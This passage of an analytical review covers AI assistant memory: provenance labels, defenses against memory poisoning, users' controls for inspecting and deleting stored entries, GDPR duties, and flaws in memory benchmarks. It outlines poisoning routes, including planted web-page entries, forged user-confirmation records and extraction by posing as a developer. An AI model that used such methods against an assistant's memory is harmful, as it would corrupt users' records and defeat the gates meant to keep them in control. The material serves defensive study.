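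Each claim should have its own label, rather than one label covering the whole conversation. *AgentKernel* (2026), a paper on an operating system for agents, labels each item separately because combining the labels of everything in a session would make most memory unusable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same dilemma. Models can lose labels when they paraphrase and combine text, but distrusting everything derived from outside content could block much of an agent's useful work.

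MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) is designed to avoid excessive distrust by measuring how much earlier entries influence a new one. When the model writes a new entry, the system records which earlier entries were in the model's input and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The new entry inherits the worst label among the earlier entries whose weight exceeds a threshold. If no weight exceeds the threshold, the system treats the new entry as trusted.

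That default lets a label lose its effect over repeated rewrites. In one scripted test, the label's weight began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewrite, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a web page's label would survive at the first four weights and vanish at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou point out that an operator can make "untrusted" the default instead, though this causes more false alarms.

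MemLineage's links also differ from MEMIR's pointers in that a link shows what influenced an entry, while a pointer is meant to show what supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that influence and support can differ, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a stricter rule, under which anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however small the text's influence. An agent can act on it only if two independent trusted sources support the relevant detail, such as a payee, or if the user approves the action. Each approval works once and covers a particular tool, value and amount.

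*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memory from the main model. A second model without access to tools searches the untrusted store and returns only placeholders. The main model can read the content behind a placeholder only after a user, or a model acting as verifier, has approved the exact text. A computer-checked proof shows that the main model behaves identically in any two runs with the same user input, the same starting conditions and the same sequence of displays and decisions at the approval screen, whatever else the untrusted store contains.

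But an approval in PerMIT also covers later uses of the same text with the same tool, with no limit on time or purpose. If Dana approved an address for one email, the assistant could use it for another email a year later. This repeats the error of treating a one-off permission as a standing rule, this time in a security system. Louck's single-use approvals avoid this error but interrupt the user more often.

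### Does tracking sources prevent contamination?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The system knows the source of a piece of text when it writes the entry.
2. The record of that source survives every merge and rewrite.
3. The record reaches the model or program that uses the entry.
4. That model or program acts on the record correctly.
5. So no entry can gain an origin, force or scope that it did not have.

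The first premise is the weakest, because software reliably knows only the channel through which text arrived. Applied to Dana's five bad entries, channel labels catch only one:

| Bad entry | Channel of the original text | Could it point to a real quotation? | What the system would also need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "User prefers replies in French" | User's message | Yes | That the request covered one letter |
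| "User is a father of two" | User's message | Yes, word for word | That someone else wrote the review |
| "User is moving to Lyon" | User's message | Yes, if the check ignores "might" | How firmly she meant it |
| "User has insomnia" | User's message | Only to her questions | That the assistant inferred it |
| "User likes Velmora luggage" | Web page | Yes | Nothing more |

The security designs assume that labels are correct, as their designers acknowledge. Louck's guarantees all depend on this assumption, and Alpay and Alpay list it among theirs. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the records of user confirmation, unauthorised actions went through in 8.8% of attacks, compared with none when the records were intact.

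Asking a model to identify the source is not a dependable alternative. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, reports that models cannot reliably tell where content came from when several sources share one input. An interface could help by recording which text the user pasted, which would flag the review. But people also paste their own writing, and they can type a role-play character sheet by hand.

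The second premise fails when only the wording of the entry records the source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user states the claim directly, and in the other it comes only from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as an outside report or an assistant's suggestion. They then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real products.

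In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source did not justify. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26% of these claims, and about two-thirds of those stored lost the limits of their source. When the instructions forced models to keep the claim, 55.8% gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim, any doubt and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%. The remaining errors are a good reason to have software copy the source into a separate field.

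A separate field could also stop an entry from becoming its own evidence, by letting a system count the entry's roots. Alpay and Alpay define the roots of a record as the original records from which it descends, so five summaries of one remark still have one root. If "Lives in Lyon" and "Enjoys riverside walks in Lyon" both go back to Dana's single "might", a system that counts roots would find one source for Lyon, not two. The count is right only if no link is missing, and two different roots can still contain the same mistake.

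The third premise is mostly an engineering matter, but it can fail during retrieval. Xu and colleagues mixed the relevant memories with 20 distractors. When the system retrieved ten memories, the gate allowed only 79% of legitimate actions, because the user's confirmation was often not among them. When it retrieved twenty, the gate allowed 99%. Removing 20% of the source information had a similar effect. No attack succeeded, but the gate allowed only 81% of legitimate actions.

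The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed for models that read labels. In tests by Xu and colleagues, readable source notes gave no protection without a gate. In invented test cases, attacks on one small model succeeded 97% of the time with the notes and 87% without them. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), which studied how models use retrieved facts, found no explicit use of source information in their answers, and reversing all the confidence scores did not change accuracy. These results fit Kwon's finding that models follow confident wording even when a tag marks it as unverified.

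Alpay and Alpay compared source labels with a gate that removes assistant summaries, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model answered yes-or-no questions about 32 invented cases, each asked twice with the options in a different order. With labelled records, it got 45 of 64 answers right. Adding one summary that contradicted the original record reduced the score to 34, even though it was clearly labelled as an assistant's summary. Five copies reduced the score to 32, the result expected from guessing. The gate necessarily kept the score at 45, because removing the summaries left the model with its original input.

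Other results are more encouraging. Zhan and colleagues had software predict a source label for each memory and store it with the entry. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. However, they had chosen the acting model partly because it respected labels best in an earlier trial. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that models of every size tested relied more on an outdated note when its label was removed, but that making the note's source look official changed little. So models can respond to a plain warning, but a developer can't count on it without testing the particular model and wording.

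A gate doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In the main tests by Xu and colleagues, the gate blocked every attack and, when the records were complete, allowed every confirmed action. This is largely by design, since the gate blocks any risky action without a recorded confirmation and the tests supplied accurate confirmations. The more serious limit is that gates control actions, not what the assistant writes. Louck concedes that untrusted memories can still bias an answer. For example, a gate wouldn't stop the assistant from addressing Dana as a father of two, because no purchase or password is involved.

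Even a complete record would not establish that a statement is true. Alpay and Alpay prove this briefly by considering two worlds in which a person signs the same statement, which is true in one and mistaken in the other. A program given only the signed statement receives the same input in both worlds, so it cannot always correctly determine whether the statement is true.

The argument therefore holds reasonably well for the limited purpose of stopping outside text from triggering actions the user did not approve. It is much weaker against accidental contamination, which usually happens because a model misjudges role and scope when it writes the memory. A model still has to make that judgement, although a source record gives the system a place to store it and a quotation lets someone check it later.

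### Computation, storage and privacy

Ouyang and Hou measured less than a millisecond per operation for signing a record's entries and tracking their descent. The model calls that fill in the record require much more computation. MEMIR uses a model to write claims for every page of conversation and again to select claims for each question, and Jin and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation. For Agent Zero Memory, Zhu and Wu report an average cost per LongMemEval question of between $0.002 and $0.05, depending on the model, and a typical wait of 6 to 21 seconds.

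Strict gates also reduce usefulness. In tests of PerMIT with four main models, scores across seven abilities ranged from 86 to 96 out of 100 with an imaginary user who always made the right approval decision. When small models made the decisions, scores ranged from 50 to 80. Real users would also make mistakes, especially if they had to approve many items.

Storage is a problem mainly for the quotations. Alpay and Alpay prove that an exact summary needs at least log₂ N bits, rounded up, where N is the number of histories it must distinguish to answer later questions. A label that records one of four speakers, six roles and three degrees of confidence has 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 possible values, so it needs only 7 bits. Dates and scopes add a little more. The original words take far more space, and no short label can replace them if someone later asks exactly what Dana said.

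Keeping those words also reduces privacy. The system has to keep a stranger's family details to show that "father of two" came from a reviewer, and Dana's late-night questions to show that insomnia was a guess. If the memory store has its own copy of the quotation, her words remain after she deletes the chat.

Security features can make deletion even harder. MemLineage keeps an append-only log, so deleting an entry adds a marker that names the entry and the reason, and a fingerprint of the original remains. This stops an attacker from altering past entries unnoticed, but it also leaves a record that Dana deleted something. The fingerprint can also reveal a short, guessable sentence, because anyone can test guesses against it. Alpay and Alpay add random data to each record before computing its fingerprint, which makes guessing much harder as long as the random data stays secret.

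One compromise is to keep quotations for a limited time and labels for longer. A year later, the system could still show that the Lyon entry began as a tentative remark on 3 November 2026, but nobody could check the label against what Dana wrote.

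## Whether users can inspect and correct what is stored

A source record helps only if somebody checks it, and Dana is the obvious person to check facts about herself. She has no children, so she can tell that an entry saying she has two is wrong without seeing its source. It would help her keep the assistant's memory accurate if she could see the stored entries, see which of them shaped an answer, edit or delete them, and approve them before the assistant saves them. A product can offer some of these controls without the others. If Dana can read and delete entries but can't see which ones the assistant used, she may never connect a recommendation for family-sized luggage with the entry about two children.

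### What four products allow

According to the companies' help pages, users of the main assistants can see and change much of what is stored, but they rarely get to approve it first.

| Power | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See entries | List of saved memories, or a summary that may leave things out | Every topic, in full | Saved instructions, plus a memory summary for some users | Saved memories |
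| See which entries shaped an answer | Sources panel, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats that Claude searched | A label for saved instructions, sometimes wrong | None described |
| Edit or delete | Yes, but the same fact may be in several places | Yes, topic by topic | Yes for saved instructions; for other details, delete the chats behind them | Yes for saved memories; inferences from past chats go all at once or through an administrator |
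| Approve before saving | No | No | No | No, only a notice afterwards |

Claude comes closest to full visibility. Anthropic says that the settings list everything Claude remembers, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes the list as a set of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. However, on workplace accounts, if the organisation's owner turns memory off, the existing entries stay, but members can't view or delete them until the owner turns it back on. Claude can then use those entries again.

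Most products save memories without asking for approval and inform the user later, if at all. Microsoft 365 Copilot displays "Memory updated" after it saves something. Claude shows a notice when it saves a sensitive topic, provided the user has allowed it to save such topics. The exception is the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, which asks before saving some details.

Users can also block memories in advance. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and Claude users can switch memory off for a single chat, though only before they send the first message. To use either option, Dana would have had to foresee that one of the three bicycle trailer reviews she was about to paste might end up in her profile.

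### What source panels leave out

OpenAI has warned since introducing its Sources panel in May 2026 that the panel may be incomplete. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says the panel may list some of the most relevant past chats instead of all the chats that ChatGPT "searched and referenced". The panel can therefore help Dana find a false memory, but a false memory that isn't listed may still have influenced the answer.

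Google says that Gemini sometimes shows the label "Your saved info" under an answer by mistake. It promises only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used from apps such as Gmail.

Google has also been rolling out an option to regenerate a personalised answer without personalisation. If the family-sized luggage disappears from the second answer, something in Dana's stored data probably caused it. But the option removes all personal data at once, so the comparison can't show which entry was responsible, and a model may give a different answer on a second attempt even with the same data.

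### Does visible memory correct itself?

The case for relying on these controls assumes that errors can't last long in a memory that its subject can read and edit:

1. Users look at what the assistant has stored.
2. They recognise the errors.
3. The entries they see are the ones the assistant uses.
4. Deleting an entry removes every copy made from it.
5. The system doesn't extract the same error again.
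6. So errors disappear from a memory that users can see and edit.

There seems to be no public figure for how often people open their assistant's memory settings, but an older case is discouraging. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a Pew Research Center survey published in 2019, found that 74% of American Facebook users had not known that the site kept a list of their traits and interests, although the list was in their settings.

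Dash and colleagues searched the ChatGPT histories for explicit memory requests, using phrases that included "remember" and "forget", and found such requests from only 25 of the 65 people with stored memories. The search would have missed anyone who deleted entries in the settings, so the other 40 may still have looked at what was stored.

OpenAI's experience is probably the best evidence that letting users inspect and delete memories doesn't ensure the memories stay accurate. The company's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, says that saved memories tended to go stale and eventually became incorrect or irrelevant. Users could see the complete list and delete entries. But an explanation of the change quoted by Thurrott, a technology news site, says the old system relied on them to manage updates by hand.

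**Recognising errors.** The average account in the ChatGPT data had about 32 memory entries, which take a few minutes to read. Dana would spot "User is a father of two" at once. She might pass over "User likes Velmora luggage" because it is plausible and harmless, which gives attackers good reason to plant entries like it. "User prefers replies in French" is even harder to recognise as an error, since she did once ask for French. She has to think about how the assistant will use the entry to see what is wrong with it.

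Users can catch some errors. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, users who saw inferences next to the messages behind them identified several of the inferences as wrong or distorted. Most memory lists don't show those messages, so a user who doubts an entry has to work out where it came from by remembering a conversation from months ago.

Users can best see what the assistant uses when its memory is shown as a list of separate entries. ChatGPT's newer summary gives only an overview, and OpenAI says it can omit details that are less important, don't suit a summary, or come from a source ChatGPT doesn't show separately. A false detail could be left out for any of these reasons.

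The "Don't mention this again" control reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. A user could easily think the information had been deleted.

**Deleting the copies.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), measured what survives when someone asks a memory system to forget something. They hid random codes in invented users' messages, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The system stored the full messages, a list of key facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. After a deletion, the researchers tried to get the agent to repeat the code by asking for it directly, asking what it recalled about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a memory dump. No model could have guessed such a code or learned it in training, so any repetition had to come from the store. The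 table gives the percentage of codes they could still recover.

| Model and form of storage | Nothing deleted | Original message cleaned | Original and derived copies cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, full messages | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, key facts | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, one-sentence summaries | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, full messages | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, key facts | 20 | 22 | 0 |

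The figure of about 20% understates the failure, because the summarising model had already dropped roughly four in five codes before anyone asked for a deletion. Any code that had reached the summary stayed there after it was deleted from the original message.

The remedy was simple once the affected summaries were identified. The researchers could rewrite them from the cleaned text, remove the code from every copy and drop any left empty, or replace the code everywhere with "[REDACTED]". All three reduced recovery of the code to zero. Each requires a record of which entries came from which message, so a system without one can't reliably delete the information.

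The deletion test used only 50 conversations, and it used random codes rather than facts about people. Real facts may survive deletion more often, because a model that summarises key facts is probably more likely to keep "has two children" than a meaningless string. They may also survive in other words, which a search for the exact string would miss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not look for traces in embeddings or caches.

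The test also doesn't show how any commercial assistant deletes data. But OpenAI's instructions show that the same information can be stored in many places. To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. Google similarly tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app it came from, because either source alone could bring it back.

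An error can return from the past chats that produced it, even after a user turns memory off. OpenAI says that if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, turning off personalisation from chat history deletes Copilot's inferences, but Microsoft says that Copilot restores them if the user turns the setting on again within 30 days. This helps someone who turned the setting off by accident, but not someone who wanted to clear out a false inference and start again.

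Deleting the chats would prevent this, but if Dana deletes the conversation in which she said she might move to Lyon, she also destroys the only proof that she said "might". It may often be better to correct the entry with a new, dated statement, such as "On 2 February 2027 Dana said she is staying where she is", and keep the old conversation as evidence.

Letting users see what is stored is not enough to ensure that errors get corrected. It works well when the error is obvious, the list is complete, and the user reads it, and less well the further a case is from those conditions. Whether users look at all matters most, because visibility has no effect until they do.

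### Older designs for user models that people can examine

Researchers worked on this problem long before chatbots had memories. From the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed what she called scrutable user models, which are records about a person that the person can examine and control. For each belief about the user, such as "knows how to search a text", her *um* toolkit stored the evidence for and against it, along with the source of that evidence. A separate procedure worked out the conclusion when a program requested it. Kay later called this approach accretion and resolution.

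In Dana's case, such a model would store her two questions about sleep as evidence, without a diagnosis. A cautious procedure could then produce no conclusion, while a less cautious one might produce the conclusion that she is short of sleep. If she objected, she could see whether the evidence was wrong or only the conclusion, and she could reject the conclusion without deleting the accurate record of her questions.

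Marek Czarkowski, who worked with Kay, tested a related system called SASY, which let people inspect how a website had adapted its pages to them. Participants understood that the site relied on a stored profile of what they had told it, and that changing the profile would change the pages. Inspecting the profile was an assigned task, so the test is evidence that people can manage a profile, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so unprompted.

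Two later designs apply the idea to language models. *Memory Sandbox* (2023), by Ziheng Huang and colleagues, displays an agent's memories as objects that users can view, edit, summarise and share between conversations. It was a demonstration and did not test whether memories became more accurate. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues displayed a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, which they read from the model's activations as it ran. The 19 people who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates, used them to expose biased answers, and felt more in control.

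That dashboard shows a limit of every memory page, which is that a model can infer things about the user from the current conversation alone. If Dana deleted every stored entry about her supposed family, the model could still guess that she has one the next time she asks about bicycle trailers.

### Rewriting the message before sending it

Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that intervenes before the assistant stores anything. A model predicts the memory that ChatGPT might write from a message, then suggests how to make the same request without tying it to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

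The researchers adapted three open models with examples from just five users, either by further training or by putting ten examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers compared a sample of predicted memories with the ones ChatGPT had saved, and rated 78% of the trained models' predictions and 84% of the prompted models' as highly similar. This suggests that ChatGPT's wording is fairly predictable, but it doesn't show that the tool can tell when ChatGPT will save something, which happened after only about 9% of messages. A tool that warned about every possible memory would interrupt users constantly.

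To test the rewording, the researchers took about 36 messages that had produced memories and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the reworded version attributed less to the user. It chose the reworded version 34 times out of 36 (94.4%) for the trained models and every time for the prompted ones. The researchers' own judgements were similar, and they found that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

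The paper's summary says that over 94% of the rewritten messages "prevent attribution". The comparison doesn't support a claim this strong, because a rewritten message can reveal less than the original and still reveal a good deal. GPT-4o had also written the sample rewordings that the models imitated, so it was judging text that imitated its own style. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether a ChatGPT account with memory turned on would save anything from the reworded messages.

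The tool is designed for privacy and would help less with provenance. "Which bands are similar to Nirvana?" reveals no more than "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT could save "User likes Nirvana" after either. Dana's pasted review would need a label rather than a rewording. Adding a few words, such as "for this letter only" or "a stranger wrote this", would sometimes help more than removing some, though the study did not test that either.

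### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for guesses. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. The court was applying an earlier directive that defined personal data in much the same way. An assistant's conclusion that Dana has insomnia is an assessment of the same sort.

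Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, judging accuracy by the purpose for which they use the data. In *Nowak*, the court explained that a wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts and credited the candidate with another person's answers.

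That example is very close to provenance contamination, because the reviewer did write "As a father of two" and the error lies in filing the words under Dana's name. The court's reasoning also suggests why labels matter in law. "On 3 November 2026 Dana said she might move to Lyon" is accurate as a record of what she said, even if she never moves, whereas "Lives in Lyon", stored so that the assistant can recommend restaurants, is inaccurate from the start.

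Three other articles give Dana something to do about it:

- Under Article 15 she can get a copy of her data. If the company did not collect an item from her, it must also give her any available information about its source.
- Under Article 16 she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. A missing "might" or a missing date seems a natural use for this.
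- Under Article 18 she can have the company restrict its use of disputed data while it checks the accuracy.

The company normally has one month to respond to a request. The word "available" weakens Article 15, because the company can disclose little about an entry's source if its system discarded that source when it wrote the entry.

Access works at least partly in practice. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used Article 15 to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and the files linked each memory entry to the message that came before it. That link would have been better placed in ChatGPT's settings, because few people ever request the data file.

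Guesses that nobody can prove or disprove are harder to correct. If an assistant stores "User avoids conflict" and Dana disagrees, it is unclear what should replace it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law gives people too little control over how companies draw conclusions about them, and proposed a right to have high-risk inferences justified. Britain's data regulator takes a more modest position in its guidance, which is that a record of an opinion isn't inaccurate just because its subject disagrees, but should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. An entry such as "User has insomnia" would fail that standard unless it were labelled as the assistant's guess from two questions.

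Health data has stronger protection, and two rulings suggest that this protection covers guesses about a person's health. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules apply to data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the court held that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. A false entry about insomnia may therefore need the same legal basis as a true one, such as Dana's explicit consent. Neither case concerned an assistant's memory, so it is unclear how courts would treat a note inferred from two questions about coffee.

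### Who should do the checking?

Users are busy and may not check their memory lists often, which affects how many errors remain. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each month a user has a 30% chance of reading the list, recognises 70% of the errors in it, removes all copies of a recognised error 80% of the time, and keeps it from coming back 90% of the time. The monthly correction rate is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 15%. If 2% of correct entries become wrong each month, the earlier formula for memory drift gives a long-run share of wrong entries of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.15), or about 12%.

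If the chance that a user reads the list falls to 5% a month, the monthly correction rate drops to 2.5% and the long-run share of wrong entries rises to 44%. Even if users recognized and deleted every wrong entry whenever they read the list, that share would fall only to about 31%, so better deletion tools can't make up for how rarely users open the page.

In the OpenAI design described in *Dreaming*, a background process revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This saves users from updating such entries themselves and fixes the most common kind of staleness, but it also records something the user never said. If the trip fell through and the user didn't mention it, the revision turns an outdated plan into a confident false statement about the past. "You were due to go to Singapore in July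 2026" would have been just as current and still true.

As systems decide more on their own what to remember, users have less involvement in a record that increasingly represents them. In the donated histories, ChatGPT had already written nearly all the memories without a detected request. Microsoft says that personalised advertisements in its consumer Copilot may draw on saved memories, so a false entry could also affect the adverts someone sees.

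Asking for approval every time would restore users' control over what is stored, but at the rate in the ChatGPT data, the assistant would have to ask after about one message in eleven. Most people would soon click "yes" without reading. That would be worse than not asking, because a careless click would mark the assistant's guess as confirmed by the user, and the security gates described earlier give user confirmation the highest level of trust below the system's own.

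Asking users to confirm a memory makes more sense if it's limited to cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm, such as health information, inferred traits, text from a pasted document or web page, and permissions for an agent to act. The question should show the source. If Dana pastes in a review whose author mentions having two children, she might see "Save that you are a father of two? From a review you pasted", which she can answer quickly. Other memories could go into an optional list, with links to the original words. However, the system must already suspect that Dana didn't write the review to know that it should ask, and a model that could always tell would not need to ask her.

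## Testing whether memory is accurate and whether it drifts

Few people will check their memory lists closely, so developers need tests that find bad entries. The usual test is to ask an assistant questions about old conversations and report the share it answers correctly. This single score combines several kinds of success and failure, and a worse memory can get a higher score.

### Four questions about one entry

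A tester can check whether an entry is true, whether the user's words support it, whether the system recorded its source correctly, and whether the assistant used the entry properly. Each entry in this table fails exactly one of these tests.

| Entry, with its source label | What happened | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana is 25" (Dana's statement) | She is 35 and lied about her age | Untrue |
| "Dana has insomnia" (assistant's guess) | She has it, but only asked about caffeine and naps | Her words don't support it |
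| "Dana might move to Lyon" (a friend's email) | She said so herself | Wrong source |
| "Dana might move to Lyon" (Dana's statement) | The assistant brings up Lyon while explaining secure websites | Misused |

*Eywa* (2026), a paper on a memory system that keeps the original conversation as evidence, separates support from truth in the same way.

A question-answering test can miss the first three faults. If the tester asks where Dana might move, the system gets full marks for "Lyon" whichever source it recorded. It also gets marks for the lucky guess about insomnia if the answer key comes from Dana's real profile, and for the wrong age if the key comes from the conversation.

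### HaluMem: a score for each step

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, scored extraction, updating and answering separately. They built long conversations for 20 invented users, with an annotated record of 14,948 memory points. After each session, they compared the system's memory with that record:

1. For extraction, recall is the share of the expected memories that the system saved, and accuracy is the average score of everything it saved.
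2. For updating, they counted how many expected changes the system made correctly, made wrongly or missed.
3. For answering, they counted correct answers, fabricated or wrong answers, and failures to answer because a memory was missing.

The conversations also contain 2,648 false claims about the user that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In one, the assistant mentions a supportive friend called Mark, although the user's friends are Linda and Joseph. A system that saves Mark as a friend has recorded the assistant's words as a fact about the user, so this part of the benchmark directly measures one kind of provenance contamination.

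The table gives percentages for five of the six systems. The last row uses a longer version of the test, in which unrelated material lengthens the average history from about 160,000 tokens to a million.

| System | Expected memories saved | Accuracy of saved entries | Assistant's false claims ignored | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74 | 60 | 45 | 62 | 67 |
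| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | not measurable | 47 | 55 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 61 | 52 | 16 | 54 |
| Mem0 | 43 | 61 | 57 | 26 | 53 |
| Memobase | 15 | 32 | 81 | 5 | 35 |
| Mem0, longer version | 3 | 46 | 88 | 1 | 28 |

MemOS gave the most correct answers but saved more than half of the assistant's false claims. The last column alone does not show how many false claims it saved. Memobase resisted the false claims best but saved few of the true ones. Mem0's resistance rose to 88% on the longer version mainly because it had almost stopped saving anything.

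The same caution applies to the update errors. No system made a wrong update in more than 2% of cases, but most missed over half of the changes, often because they had never saved the earlier fact.

Mem0 still answered 28% of the questions correctly on the longer version, though it had only 3% of the expected memories. Much of this score is probably due to the 828 questions, out of 3,467, that are about something the user never mentioned. A system with an empty memory could score 24% by always answering that it doesn't know.

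The rankings need some caution because several of the benchmark's designers also developed MemOS, which ranked first. GPT-4o helped build the data, wrote the answers and scored the results, although people checked the annotations for 700 sessions and judged 95.7% correct. The benchmark's false claims come only from the assistant, so it doesn't test how these systems handle a pasted review or a request meant to apply to only one letter.

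### MemFail: finding the step that failed

HaluMem scores the steps side by side. MemFail, the benchmark by Garg and colleagues, traces each wrong answer back to one step. A judge model receives the question, the correct answer, everything in the store and everything the system retrieved. It then works through four checks:

1. If the store has no trace of the needed fact, the judge records a storage error.
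2. If the fact is there but has lost a critical detail, it records a summary error.
3. If the stored fact is sound but the system did not retrieve it, it records a retrieval error.
4. If the system retrieved the fact and the answer is still wrong, it records a reasoning error.

The test of dropped conditions is the most directly relevant to provenance, because a claim that loses its "only if" becomes broader than the original. The test uses 100 rules about an invented character, each written in two versions. The easy version states the whole rule in one sentence. The hard version splits the rule across three non-adjacent sentences in an essay of 8 to 12 sentences.

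All four systems compressed the hard essays too much and lost or altered important details. In one published failure, a character named Thorne builds clockwork figures only when Thorne's motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system stored that Thorne builds the figures and keeps a chart of productive weeks, but it omitted the threshold. When the tester asked about a day when Thorne's motivation was 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not", but the correct answer was a definite no.

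Garg and colleagues also varied the model that each memory system uses internally. Stronger models generally didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, perhaps because they wrote longer entries that cluttered the answering model's input. The researchers conclude that a memory system's design limits it more than its model's intelligence does. But each test had about 100 questions, so it could miss a gain of several points, and at least three of the four internal models were small.

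The model seems to matter more for keeping track of sources. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models the same instructions for writing memories, and the share of claims that gained unjustified authority ranged from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of that gap comes from GPT-5.5 storing less. Among the claims each model stored, the share was about 46% for GPT-5.5 and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

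Storing whole conversations removes summary errors, but retrieval errors remain. A system that did this performed best on the dropped conditions and worst on questions that required several scattered facts, because it often failed to retrieve them all.

People who checked 364 of the judge's labels agreed with 98.4% of them. None of the 364 was a reasoning error, so the check doesn't show how well the judge recognises those. The distinction between storage and summary errors is also hard to apply. In one published example, Pixel watches birds *only* from the kitchen windowsill. The stored memory includes the habit but omits the "only", which fits the definition of a summary error, but the paper lists it as a storage error.

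A simpler method is to give the answering model three inputs and compare its scores. *LazyMem* (2026) reproduces results of this kind from the AMA-Bench benchmark. The model scored 0.46 with the original text, between 0.27 and 0.37 with the memories that four systems had built from that text, and between 0.20 and 0.26 with only what each system retrieved. The drops show how much each step lost without anyone having to judge individual entries, but they don't show whether the lost detail was a name, a date or a hedge such as "might".

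### Why answer scores mislead

LoCoMo, one of the two benchmarks on which Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR, is still a standard way to rank memory systems. An audit by penfieldlabs, *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), found 99 errors in its answer key, an error rate of 6.4%. One answer includes a Ferrari model that appears only in a search term for a stock photo, and no memory system receives that search term. Another gives the wrong date for "last Saturday".

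Twenty-four of the errors in the answer key are provenance errors, which credit a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that tracked speakers perfectly would lose marks on those questions.

A system that answered every question correctly would agree with the answer key on 1,441 of 1,540 questions, or 93.57%. Zhu and Wu reported 93.60% for Agent Zero Memory, and *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reported 94.4%, though possibly on a different selection of questions. On the same 1,540 questions, a score above 93.57% means that the system matched some wrong answers in the key or the judge accepted answers it should have rejected.

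The auditors also tested the judge by writing deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and scoring them with GPT-4o mini and the same prompts as published evaluations. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail. The grading instructions explain much of this leniency. *Cognis* (2026) reproduces a version of them, adapted from Mem0, that tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". In October, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) still used grading prompts from Mem0 and another system.

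A lenient judge can reverse a ranking. If a share a of answers is right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

reported score = a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose system A answers 60% of questions correctly and makes specific errors on the rest, and the judge accepts 11% of those errors. Its reported score is 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.40, or about 64%. System B answers only 50% correctly but gives vague answers to the rest, and the judge accepts 63% of those. Its score is 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.50, or about 82%. The audit doesn't show how often real systems give vague answers, so the distortion in published rankings could be much smaller.

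Scoring answers instead by how many words they share with the answer key is too strict. *Synthius-Mem* gives the example of a user with two cats and a dog. An answer that lists all three animals by name is correct but shares few words with the key. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the two methods gave scores 27.5 points apart for the same answers.

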